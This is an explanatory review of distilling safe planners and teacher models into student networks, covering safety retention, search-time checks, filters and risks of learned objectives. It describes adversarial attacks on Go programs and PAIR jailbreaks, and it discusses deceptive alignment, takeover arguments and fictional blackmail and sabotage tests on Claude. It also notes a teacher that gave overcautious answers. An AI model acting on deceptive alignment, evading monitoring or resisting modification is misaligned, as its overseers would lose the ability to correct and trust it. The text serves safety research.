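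In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether transferred safety would last. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned safe behaviour during its original training, on web text that its developers had rewritten to remove or explain dangerous material. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, is its ordinary counterpart. One version of the student learned from the teacher's judgement of the student's own text, and another learned from text the teacher wrote. The researchers then trained every model on harmless school mathematics, which is known to weaken safety training, and measured how often each complied with harmful requests.

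| Model | Before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Student, off-policy distillation | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |

The two distilled students looked almost equally safe at first and differed clearly only after the later training. The teacher also mattered. On-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety training produced a student whose compliance rose from 1.78% to 15.82%. Larger Llama students also kept some of the benefit, with about 12% compliance after mathematics training, compared with 17–19% for ordinary safety training. But when a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful, the SmolLM2 student lost its advantage over ordinary safety training, while the teacher remained much safer.

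Training on the student's own text probably accounts for a good part of the gain, since the results agree with the theory and with each other. But both comparisons changed something else too. Fu and colleagues gave the on-policy student the teacher's full probabilities and the other student only finished answers. Shang and colleagues used reverse KL on-policy and forward KL off-policy. An experiment that varied only who writes the text would measure how much of the gain comes from that change.

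### When the teacher has no good answer

A Bayesian agent can compute an action after almost any history, including one that includes a student's mistakes, but a theorem about the agent's own runs doesn't necessarily imply that this action is safe. Suppose a controller provably never lets a tank overheat. A student that does overheat the tank needs to learn what to do next, but the proof may not cover what the controller would do with a tank that is already too hot.

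Language-model teachers have the same problem, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured in *EOPSA*. They let a student write the first part of an answer to a harmful request, had a teacher with refusal instructions finish it, and checked whether the whole answer was safe. Early in training, the teacher's success rate fell steeply as the student's part got longer. The corrections at late tokens therefore came from a teacher that could no longer make the answer safe. They then limited the student's answers to the longest of three candidate lengths at which the teacher still succeeded at least 75% of the time. The limit began at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 after 50 training steps, as the student improved. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average rate of safe answers to 86.1%, from 82.8% with a fixed limit of 1,024. A fixed limit of 512 did nearly as well, at 85.1%.

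The gain is small, but the measurement is valuable because it comes close to testing recoverability directly. It also indicates the size of the remaining gap, since a teacher that fails in one rescue out of four can still provide useful training data, but the 10⁻⁸ bound requires a failure rate of around one in a million. Realistically, only a proof that covers the teacher from a wider set of starting situations could establish a rate that low. Until such a proof exists, engineers should end each training run when the student leaves the set of situations that the theorem covers.

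A teacher's answers can also be safe but unhelpful. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, gave the teacher copy of an image-and-text model a written list of safety principles. The distilled student beat the original model on safety in 65% of comparisons but on helpfulness in only 25%. The principles had narrowed the teacher's answers to short, overcautious ones, and reverse KL training narrowed the student's further. To remedy this, they retrained the teacher on a mixture of safe and informative answers before distilling it. On-policy training brings a student closer to the teacher's behavior, good or bad, so engineers should inspect the teacher's answers in the situations the student reaches before training on them.

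### Situations nobody visited

DAgger labels only the situations that come up while the student is running. If a warning light comes on in one run out of 10,000, there is an 82% chance that it never comes on in 20 rounds of 100 runs. Adding more rounds helps slowly, and as the student improves, it produces fewer examples of its old mistakes. DAgger keeps all earlier data, which helps because a student trained only on its latest runs could forget how to recover from errors it has stopped making.

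The student's own runs are a good sample of ordinary use, but attackers will search for situations those runs didn't reach. PAIR is an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting a harmful request in light of the target's replies. Against PAIR, OPSA did worse than training on fixed answers in three of the five models that Fu and colleagues tested. On the largest Qwen model, for example, the attack succeeded 12.8% of the time after OPSA and 8.6% after training on fixed answers.

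### Choosing a method

Cloning is enough if the recorded runs come from the exact agent in the theorem, the student can match that agent, and there are plenty of runs. Sriraman and colleagues note that, under those conditions, access to the teacher during training can't improve on cloning in the worst case. In practice, a student error rate that is about the same in the situations the student reaches itself as in those the teacher reaches suggests that cloning is enough.

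If the error rate is much higher in the student's own situations, the engineers should find out whether the teacher can recover from them. They can stop the student's simulated runs at random points, let the teacher finish them, and compare the results with those of ordinary teacher runs. If the teacher soon recovers, correction is worth the extra teacher time, especially for a small student or a noisy teacher. If it doesn't, as on the tightrope, the engineers should focus on preventing the first mistake, either by collecting more teacher data from just before the dangerous moments or by having the student ask the teacher during deployment.

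If a student's mistake could cause the harm that the theorem rules out, engineers should correct the student only in simulation. The test behind the transfer inequality is safe even on the real system, because the teacher makes every decision and engineers only record what the student would have done. If no adequate simulator exists, engineers can still clone the teacher and test the clone this way, but they shouldn't train it by letting it make mistakes on the real system.

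## Keeping the safety checks a planner makes when a network replaces its search

A planner chooses an action by simulating the outcome of each of several options. Much of its safety can come from this process. It may reject every plan that breaks a constraint in simulation, test plans against several models of the world and keep only those that are safe in all of them, or search for longer when a mistake would be serious. A search-time check is a test that a planner applies to candidate plans during its search.

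Amortization replaces the planner's search and safety checks with one pass through a network, which uses as much computation on a trivial decision as on a dangerous one. The training data usually contain only the plan the planner chose, not the plans it rejected or why it rejected them. When a safety check doesn't change the planner's choice, a student without the check gives the same answer.

### A veto that the student never learned

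Suppose a warehouse robot's planner finds the quickest route for each trip, simulates it, and takes a slower route if the simulation shows a collision with a person. It rejects the quickest route once in 10,000 decisions. A student that always takes the quickest route agrees with the planner 99.99% of the time, but whenever they disagree, the student takes a route on which the simulation shows a collision. This happens in about 1% of 100-decision runs.

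A test of 10,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing no veto, in which case a student that has not learned the planner's vetoes still scores 100%. The fault is also hard to see in the training loss, because giving the planner's slower route a probability of only 1% in the vetoed cases raises the student's average loss by less than 0.0005 nats.

Engineers should therefore log every veto and test the student separately on the vetoed decisions, where this student would score zero. They can also train the student on those decisions more often. But a student could pass the separate test by learning to avoid the one aisle where most of the vetoes happened. If people start using another aisle, the planner's simulation will include them, but the student will keep avoiding the old aisle.

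### Chess without search

Stockfish, the strongest chess program of its time, searches long sequences of moves and replies before it plays. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, distilled it into a network that plays without searching. They ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, about 24 years of computing on a single machine. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the chance of winning that Stockfish gave each move. The network plays the move with the highest predicted chance.

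On the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, the student reached 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It was rated only 2299 both against other programs online and in a tournament that included its teacher, Stockfish, which was rated 2711. By the standard formula, a gap of 412 points means the student would score about 9% against Stockfish. The student failed 4.6% of a set of puzzles, compared with 0.2% for Stockfish. The two online ratings may not be comparable, because people and programs mostly play among themselves. However, a chess master who studied the games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

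A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the student's input describes only the current position, not the moves that led to it. The researchers added a check outside the network that sets a move's winning chance to 50% if it would complete a third repetition. This prevents accidental draws on the next move, but the student still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

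The student also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves needed, but the researchers had recorded all such cases as a 100% chance of winning. The student therefore couldn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, so it could switch between winning plans without completing any, and it sometimes drew or even lost. To fix this, the researchers checked with Stockfish whenever the student's five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%. If Stockfish also rated them that high, the student played the one Stockfish ranked highest.

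A larger network would not solve either problem, because the history of the game would still be missing from the inputs and the distance to checkmate from the labels. A student network could likewise lose a safety check that depends on a running total or a deadline.

### How much search protects a Go program

KataGo, the strongest public Go program, continually distils its own search. Its network suggests moves, a tree search explores them, and training adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search preferred. Because KataGo can play with any amount of search, or none, researchers can measure how much protection the search provides.

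In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. The most successful of these adversaries lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. The adversary does not play Go well, and human amateurs beat it. Its results against KataGo were as follows, where a visit is roughly one position examined in the search.

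| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because they come from only 50 games each. At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits can take over an hour per move. Wang and colleagues also cite an attack by Timbers and colleagues on a copy of AlphaZero. The attack won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

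KataGo's developer has since added positions from the ring attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a newly trained adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The paper also tests two more defences. After nine rounds of training against successive adversaries, KataGo still lost 42% of games to the last of them at 65,536 visits. A Go program built on a transformer instead of KataGo's type of network lost 78% of its games at the same amount of search. Search worked much better against some other attacks. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

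More search helps, but no particular amount makes the program safe. KataGo's search follows the rules of Go exactly when it simulates moves, but it relies on the network to judge the resulting positions, and the network misjudges these rings. In Wang and colleagues' games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. A planner that checks simulated states directly against a written constraint doesn't rely on a network's judgement in this way, so these results probably understate how much protection that kind of search can give.

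### Why safe behaviour may transfer badly to new tasks

A planner repeats its checks on every new task, while a student has to generalize from the tasks in its training data. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety makes generalizing harder. They trained some students to imitate a safe teacher and others to imitate a teacher that did the same tasks but ignored safety, then measured how far each student's outputs were from its teacher's. The units of these errors differ between settings, so the errors are comparable only within a setting.

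| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids banned zones | 0.61 | 145 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer-records software | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer-records software | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

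In the last setting, the teacher was GPT-5.2, prompted with or without safety requirements, and the student was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The safe teacher would, for example, warn the user about an invalid email address before continuing. On familiar tasks, its student matched it about as well as the other student matched the unsafe teacher, but on new tasks the safe teacher's student was clearly the worse match.

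The quadcopter tasks, each with a different destination, suggest a reason. Moving the destination by a few centimetres hardly changes the direct path, but that path may now cross a banned zone, and the safe path may have to go around the other side. Safe behaviour can therefore change abruptly between similar tasks.

Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for linear control, where the next state is Ax + Bu plus a disturbance, x is the current state and u is the action. A task specifies how heavily to penalize each kind of deviation from the target. The unsafe teacher uses the best controller for ordinary random disturbances, and the safe one uses the best controller for the worst disturbances of limited total size. The Lipschitz constant of a teacher is the largest ratio between a change in its controller and the change in the task that caused it. Under certain assumptions,

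Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(unsafe).

Here R is the penalty on control effort, ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector, and α is a number up to 1 that measures how well the extremes of A, B and R line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the theorem applies only when ‖A‖ is below about 0.26, and the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). At ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe teacher's constant is at least 3.3 times as large. At ‖A‖ = 0.2, the factor is 0.83, so the theorem doesn't show that safety makes the task harder. In simulations, the safe teacher's constant was consistently larger, even when the theorem's assumptions didn't hold.

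The theorem covers disturbances but not banned zones. It uses a large Lipschitz constant as a sign that learning will be difficult, but doesn't bound the student's error. The experiments measured distance from the teacher and didn't count accidents. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a student that is safe on familiar tasks will be safe on new ones, especially when a program could run the safety check directly.

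### Distilling the deliberation itself

Deliberative alignment trains a language model on a teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers. The teacher receives a request with the relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. Engineers filter out poor examples, remove the policy from the prompt, and train the student to produce the answer and the reasoning that records the safety check.

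Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried this with seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't consistently safer, and the gap between teachers and students remained after further reinforcement learning. Weak teachers also damaged the students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

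The researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, and many of the requests that had first produced an unsafe answer now produced mostly safe ones. When the student gave unsafe answers, its internal activations were closer to those of the original model before distillation. This suggests that the student had learned to write out the reasoning without fully losing its old behaviour.

The researchers picked whichever of the eight answers was least similar to the original model's by this measure. On three sets of attacks, this lowered the success rate by an average of 28%, 31% and 35%, but most of the attacks that had worked before still worked. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by 8% and 11%. The method in effect adds a small search back at run time, and the model had to generate eight times as much text for each reply.

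### Designing the teacher to tolerate errors

Predictive control is a planning method common in engineering. At every step, the controller works out the best sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, carries out the first action, and plans again. This planning is slow, so engineers often train a network to imitate the controller, an approach called approximate predictive control.

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) proved a safety theorem for the teacher that allows for the student's errors. Their planner controlled the coolant flow in a simulated chemical reactor. It kept a margin from every limit, and the margins widened later in the plan because the effects of errors can build up. They proved that the reactor stays within its limits even if every action is wrong by up to η = 0.0051, where the flow ranges from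 0 to 2. The guarantee therefore holds for any student whose error never exceeds η. This method suits continuous actions like this one.

The student was run from 34,980 random starting points and compared with the teacher at every step. Its error stayed within η throughout 99.87% of the runs. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far this sample rate is likely to be from the true rate, here by 0.87 percentage points at 99% confidence. At that confidence, the student is therefore safe from at least 99% of starting points drawn in the same way. Preparing and validating the student took about 500 hours on one PC, after which each decision took 3 milliseconds instead of 0.71 seconds.

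A limit of 1% is much weaker than the one-in-a-billion guarantees that some teachers might have. The full guarantee would require proving that the error stays within η in every state, which is hard for a large network. Wide margins also make the planner more cautious and can leave some situations with no acceptable plan. Still, it is valuable to design a teacher to tolerate small errors. Theorists might be able to build a similar tolerance into an infra-Bayesian agent by including in its hypotheses environments that sometimes carry out a slightly different action from the one the agent chose.

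### Running the check outside the network

A filter applies the check to the student's plan before the plan takes effect. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, describe a version that is safe however inaccurate the network is:

1. The network proposes a whole sequence of actions.
2. A program simulates the sequence. It checks that no step breaks a constraint and that the sequence ends in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
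3. If the sequence passes and costs no more than the plan already in storage, it becomes the current plan. Otherwise, the system keeps the stored plan.
4. The system carries out the first action of the current plan, removes it, and adds one action from the backup controller at the end. The result is the stored plan for the next step.

If the current plan is safe, the next stored plan is too, because it consists of actions that have already passed the check and one from the backup controller. A system that starts with a safe plan therefore always has one. Even if the network produced only nonsense, the system would keep following its stored plan.

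On a simulated quadcopter flying near a wall, the network stayed within the limits in 84.8% of runs on its own and in all runs with the filter. The system used the stored plan in only 8% of steps. A decision took about 0.2 milliseconds, roughly one ten-thousandth of the time full planning took.

*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on four simulated systems. The networks broke a constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs without the filter and in none with it. The filter accepted at least 97% of the networks' plans, and decisions took under half a millisecond, compared with 12 to 35 milliseconds for the planner. The acceptance rate depended largely on how strict the filter's cost test was. For a robot arm, the filter accepted only 4.4% of plans when their cost could not exceed that of the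 stored plan. Allowing slightly higher costs, within a limit that still guarantees progress towards the target, raised this to 97.1%.

Clement and colleagues trained these networks by simulating the networks' plans and penalizing high costs and broken constraints, not by distilling a planner. Without the filter, a network trained this way reached the robot arm's target in 91% of runs, while networks trained to imitate the planner never reached it. The recorded examples used for imitation all began with the arm at rest, so none showed a plan that started with the arm moving.

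The filter restores the guarantee if its simulation matches the real system, the system starts with a safe plan, and the backup controller works throughout its region. These conditions are hard to meet. Clement and colleagues checked the backup region only at a dense sample of points for two of their four systems, and their theorem doesn't cover noisy measurements.

The filter also has to test for the property. Before they found the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. They then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But a new adversary trained against the protected version learned the ring attack.

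Checking a plan usually takes much less computation than finding one. Suppose a planner simulates 10,000 candidate plans in each of 20 world models, at one millisecond per simulation. Each decision takes the planner 200 seconds, while a filter that tests only the student's plan in the same 20 models takes 0.02 seconds.

### Predicting the check's verdict

If the teacher's world model is very slow, even one check per decision may take too long. Engineers can then train the student to predict the check's verdict as well as the action. This also makes better use of the planner's work, since it has already evaluated the plans it rejected. In a comparison of small chess networks, Ruoss and colleagues found that a student trained on the value of every legal move solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one trained only on the best move solved 65.7%. Most of the difference seems to come from the larger number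 of labels, but a planner that evaluates its alternatives produces those labels anyway.

If the warehouse robot could predict 99% of the vetoes, the share of runs with a vetoed route would fall from 1% to 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of vetoes would require testing it on about 300 vetoed decisions without a miss, and collecting those would take about three million planner decisions. To reduce the share to one run in a billion, the robot could miss no more than one veto in ten million, and confirming that would take about 300 billion planner decisions.

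Those figures also depend on the robot meeting the same kinds of situation as in the test. A network that predicts both the action and the verdict may get both wrong in the same unfamiliar situation, much as KataGo builds the ring and also predicts that it will win.

As Hose and colleagues point out, a learned filter restores the guarantee only if its error has a limit that holds everywhere. For example, if the predicted distance between the robot and the nearest person is never wrong by more than 20 centimetres, a robot that rejects every route with a predicted distance of 20 centimetres or less will never accept a route that hits someone. Without such a limit, the filter only reduces the risk.

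### Falling back to search

The student can also make the easy decisions and leave the rest to the planner. If the planner takes a minute per decision and handles 1% of them, 100 decisions take about a minute instead of 100 minutes. The system must still be able to wait a minute when the planner takes over.

It is hard to decide when to call the planner. The student's confidence is an unreliable signal, since KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% in games it was about to lose. When Pathmanathan and Huang chose the answer in which the student was most confident, the attacks' success rate rose by between 46% and 87%.

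In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues use a safe guide to protect a student that is still learning. They train the guide in a simulator to explore without exceeding a limit on expected cost. On the real task, the guide collects the first data, and the student imitates it until the student becomes reliable. They prove that the guide remains safe on the real task if the cost limit there is no stricter than in training and the guide's description of the state includes everything that affects the expected cost. The limit applies to an average, so it still allows a few unsafe actions. The proof covers the guide acting alone, so runs in which control passes between guide and student need a separate argument.

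To restore the guarantee, the fallback must call the planner before every decision where the student could cause harm, and the planner must be able to continue safely from the state in which it takes over. A rule about the situation can meet this requirement better than a measure of confidence. Suppose the warehouse robot can't hit anyone before its next decision if the nearest person is more than 10 metres away. Engineers could run the planner whenever someone is within 10 metres and let the student drive the rest of the time. If the planner provably avoids collisions from every state in which it takes over, the guarantee holds whatever the student has learned. If someone is within 10 metres in 5% of decisions, a run would take about five minutes.

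## Judging whether the student has learned a different objective

A rule that calls the planner whenever someone is nearby protects people regardless of what the student has learned. Where engineers can't write such a rule, safety depends on how the student acts in new situations. That may depend on its inner objective, which is a goal that the network represents internally and uses to choose its actions. This objective can differ from the teacher's goal even if the student and teacher have agreed on every decision so far.

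Suppose a teacher agent in a warehouse takes each parcel to whichever loading bay shows a green light, and the light is on at bay 1 in every recorded run. A student that learned to go to the green light and a student that learned to go to bay 1 make identical decisions in those runs. If the light later comes on at bay 2, the second student still drives to bay 1, where people may be working.

### The argument, premise by premise

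Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the worry its standard form. They had reinforcement learning mostly in mind. Applied to distillation, their argument runs as follows:

1. Many different internal procedures would reproduce the teacher's decisions in training.
2. Some of these procedures pursue a goal, meaning that they compare possible actions by how well each one serves it.
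3. Some of those goals differ from the teacher's.
4. The training loss depends only on the student's outputs, so it can't separate procedures whose outputs are the same.
5. Situations that arise after deployment can separate them, and a student with a different goal may then do things the teacher never would.

It is hard to deny that many procedures fit the same data. Whether training would find one that pursues a goal is much less certain. Hubinger and colleagues think it becomes more likely as tasks become more varied, and they illustrate this with a toy model. Training has P bits of "optimization power" to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of those bits, and the rest go into tuning habits for each kind of task. The total for each task is then

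(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x, so x can be at most 100. With five kinds of task, a network made only of habits gets 200 bits per task, while one made only for searching gets 100. With 100 kinds of task, habits provide only 10 bits per task, while searching still provides 100. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications, but it gives a reason to expect more inner search in a student trained on many tasks.

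Distillation can make inner search more or less likely in the student. The teacher is itself a planner, and planning may be a compact way to predict a planner. But a student that answers in one pass has little time to search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalizing computing time makes inner search less likely. They also suggest that where inner search does arise, the penalty favours proxy goals, which take less computation to work out than the intended goal and usually lead to the same actions.

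One example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well until it finds that the soil in a potted plant is a richer source of dust. Another robot's objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It behaves well only because of this mistake, so learning more about the world would make it behave worse. A student like that could pass every test at the end of training and change later if engineers let it keep learning.

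They also describe a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. An agent whose objective is to turn on the light and one whose objective is to press the button behave identically. In reinforcement learning, the timing of the reward is a clue, because it arrives when the lamp turns on, ten seconds after the press. A student trained only on a teacher's button presses lacks that clue because its data don't include the reward. To distinguish the two objectives, it would need to see what the teacher does when the lamp is broken.

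### A student that expects to be tested

The student that drives to bay 1 has generalized incorrectly. If a test includes a light at another bay, the student will make the same mistake in the test as in the warehouse. Adding such cases to its training data should correct the mistake.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more worrying possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. The network has its own goal, knows what its training rewards, and behaves as its trainers want so that they won't change that goal. In their example, an agent wants to reach corner B of a small grid, while its trainers want it to reach corner A. The agent makes five runs, and the trainers correct it only during the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and to B on the rest, it reaches B three times. Adding test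 cases doesn't reliably correct such an agent, because it can pass those too in order to protect its goal.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives three conditions for deceptive alignment, in which a network with a different objective behaves as intended during training to avoid being modified. The network's objective must extend beyond the next update to its weights. The network must know that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

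The last condition is easy to meet in distillation, because engineers usually freeze the student before they deploy it. Whether the student knows about its training depends on the data it has seen. A language model may have read about its own training methods, but a network that has only received warehouse coordinates has little to infer them from. The condition about long-term goals looks hardest to meet. Hubinger and colleagues think such goals are most likely to arise when the training setup encourages planning across runs, but an imitation loss only compares each decision with the teacher's, so later effects don't change the score. A student could still pick up a long-term goal by copying a teacher that has one.

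### Why low imitation loss can't settle the matter

Changes of loading bay are rare, like the warehouse planner's vetoes, so they barely affect the average loss, and an ordinary test may contain none. A deceptively aligned student might have no extra loss no matter how many such cases the test contained.

The transfer inequality gives some protection here because its proof makes no assumption about the student's objective. If the tests bound the distance between the student's runs and the teacher's, and deployed runs start and unfold in the same way as the tested ones, then the bound also holds in deployment, even for a student with a harmful objective. Such a student can't behave badly only in deployment if nothing in its input distinguishes deployment from a test.

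Deployment usually differs from the recorded runs in some way. The date is later, the camera is a different model, or the student's actions begin to have effects that the recorded runs never had. Ordinary testing also gives bounds too loose to rule out a student that pursues its own goal in an occasional run.

Preferring simple students doesn't solve the problem either, because a network with a hidden goal may not be much more complicated than one that only predicts. Demski points out in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that a network that predicts goal-driven agents already has to represent goals and planning, so it may need little extra to pursue a goal itself. It may even be possible to turn any harmless hypothesis into a treacherous one by adding a short piece of code. Nobody has found a measure of complexity, whether based on length or running time, that reliably scores the harmful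 version as more complex.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced network trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No one has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept extinction if they had such control. A network that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell from one. Since an advanced imitator probably imitates well, they think anyone who predicts this outcome needs an unusually careful argument. They examine six arguments for it and reject them all.

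Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good predictor must decide what to attend to, that it makes these decisions in order to predict accurately, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve with control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that an inner agent of this kind needs a model of what its choices do. So far, its choices have affected only the computation it is part of, and its job ends when the prediction is produced. A model limited to that computation explains everything the agent has experienced, while one in which its choices also affect the outside world needs extra assumptions that no observation supports. The agent would therefore have no reason to look for ways to influence the world.

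Paul Christiano suggested in 2016 that an ideal predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data. Such beings could supply correct data for a long time and then insert a well-timed, deliberate error that served their interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to pick our world out of all the worlds they might want to influence, so a hypothesis that draws a world from the same set directly, without the beings, fits the data equally well and is simpler. Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will build.

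David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might explain some human actions as perfect planning and then plan perfectly itself. But a predictor has to fit all of its data, and nobody in the data first takes over the world to be sure of success, as a perfect planner would. A model that switches from human planning to perfect planning in a few contexts would be more complicated than one that predicts human planning throughout.

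In a story by Gwern Branwen, a text predictor concludes that it is in the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the plot. Branwen considers the story only plausible enough to discuss, and Cohen and Hutter think this scenario is unlikely unless someone sets it up deliberately. Even then, the predictor would be imitating a human author, who can describe a takeover in a story but doesn't know how to carry one out.

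In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that anything that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain that kind of reasoning. Cohen and Hutter agree that it might, but say it would need only ordinary human reasoning, which is a bit lazy. They add that a planning subroutine only returns a plan. If it works out which emails would get a computer built, nothing happens until another part of the system sends them.

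Cohen and Hutter give most space to deceptive alignment. The examples in Hubinger and colleagues' paper are reinforcement learners, and Cohen and Hutter object to applying its conclusions to imitators without a new argument. They see no reason why an agent inside an imitator would come to believe that it lives in a world that continues after the next change to its weights. They also doubt that such an agent could protect itself. A deceptive imitator must contain one part that works out what a person would do and a scheming part that approves the answer during training. Since the scheming part always approves, a constant could replace it. Training keeps adjusting all the weights, so it would tend to repurpose the weights in that part for something more useful.

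They don't consider this last point decisive, because it depends on the network's design. If the schemer and the imitator share weights, training may have to preserve some of the schemer along with the imitator. They still expect the schemer to degrade, much as a network trained on images and audio gets worse at audio once its training no longer includes any.

### Objections to the case for safety

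A common objection is that lack of ability may be the only reason people haven't taken over the world. No demonstrator has held the powers an advanced imitator might gain, so records of demonstrators' behavior are poor evidence of what a good imitation would do with those powers. Defenders answer that people usually gain power gradually, that most don't want unlimited power, and that hardly anyone would choose extinction. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how people would behave in conditions nobody has observed.

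If imitators are safe mainly because they are no more capable than people, their safety is little evidence about their motives. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalize beyond the abilities of the people imitated. But a student running as thousands of copies could still have more power than any of its demonstrators.

A theoretical teacher has the same gap in its records. For example, it may never have had the chance to switch off its own monitoring. Engineers can simulate that situation and compute what the teacher would do, which they can't do with a person, but they have to think of the situation first and have enough computing power.

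The reply to Krueger is also weaker for such a teacher. Cohen and Hutter doubt that anyone could collect a dataset of perfectly planned actions, but an ideal Bayesian planner's runs would provide such a dataset. A student of an infra-Bayesian agent might likewise learn ordinary reward maximization, if that is simpler and rarely conflicts with the agent's actions in the data. Even with human data, a network might learn planning in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and so be dangerous until further training taught it those limits.

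The case for safety also relies on an advanced imitator still imitating well in situations unlike its training, which is the point in doubt. Demski objects to rebutting the six stories one at a time, because they are examples of how things might go wrong, and refuting them all wouldn't solve the basic problem, which is that no theorem connects the training loss to the goals a network ends up with. This is as true of predictors as of reinforcement learners.

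In Cohen and Hutter's proof with other colleagues about KL penalties, the ideal Bayesian imitator keeps a small probability of reward-seeking behaviour after an unprecedented event. An imitator that just samples its actions will almost never switch to this behaviour, but an agent trained for reward on top of it can seek the behaviour out. The two papers are therefore consistent, and together they support not training a distilled student further for reward after imitation.

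Their rebuttals make it seem unlikely that a pure imitator would contain a schemer, especially if the imitator was trained on narrow data. But their conclusion is about human demonstrators and extinction. A student can do things far less severe than extinction that its teacher's theorem still rules out, and the bay-1 student can do them without scheming.

### Evidence from trained networks

Simple misgeneralization does happen. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and his collaborators reported on an agent trained by reinforcement learning in the platform game CoinRun, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The result shows that a network can keep its skill and lose the intended goal, which could happen just as easily to a student imitating a coin-seeking teacher on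 the same levels. The network may not have represented a goal at all, since "keep going right" could be a mere habit.

The most detailed evidence for large language models comes from *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, and tested it on fictional dilemmas in which it could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on other data and measured how often it still misbehaved.

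| Training data | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of good conduct in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reasoned about ethics | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to the test's improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on one such audit, even though its training data resembled the test much less. The quality of the answers in the advice data also mattered. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the dilemmas rose to 19%.

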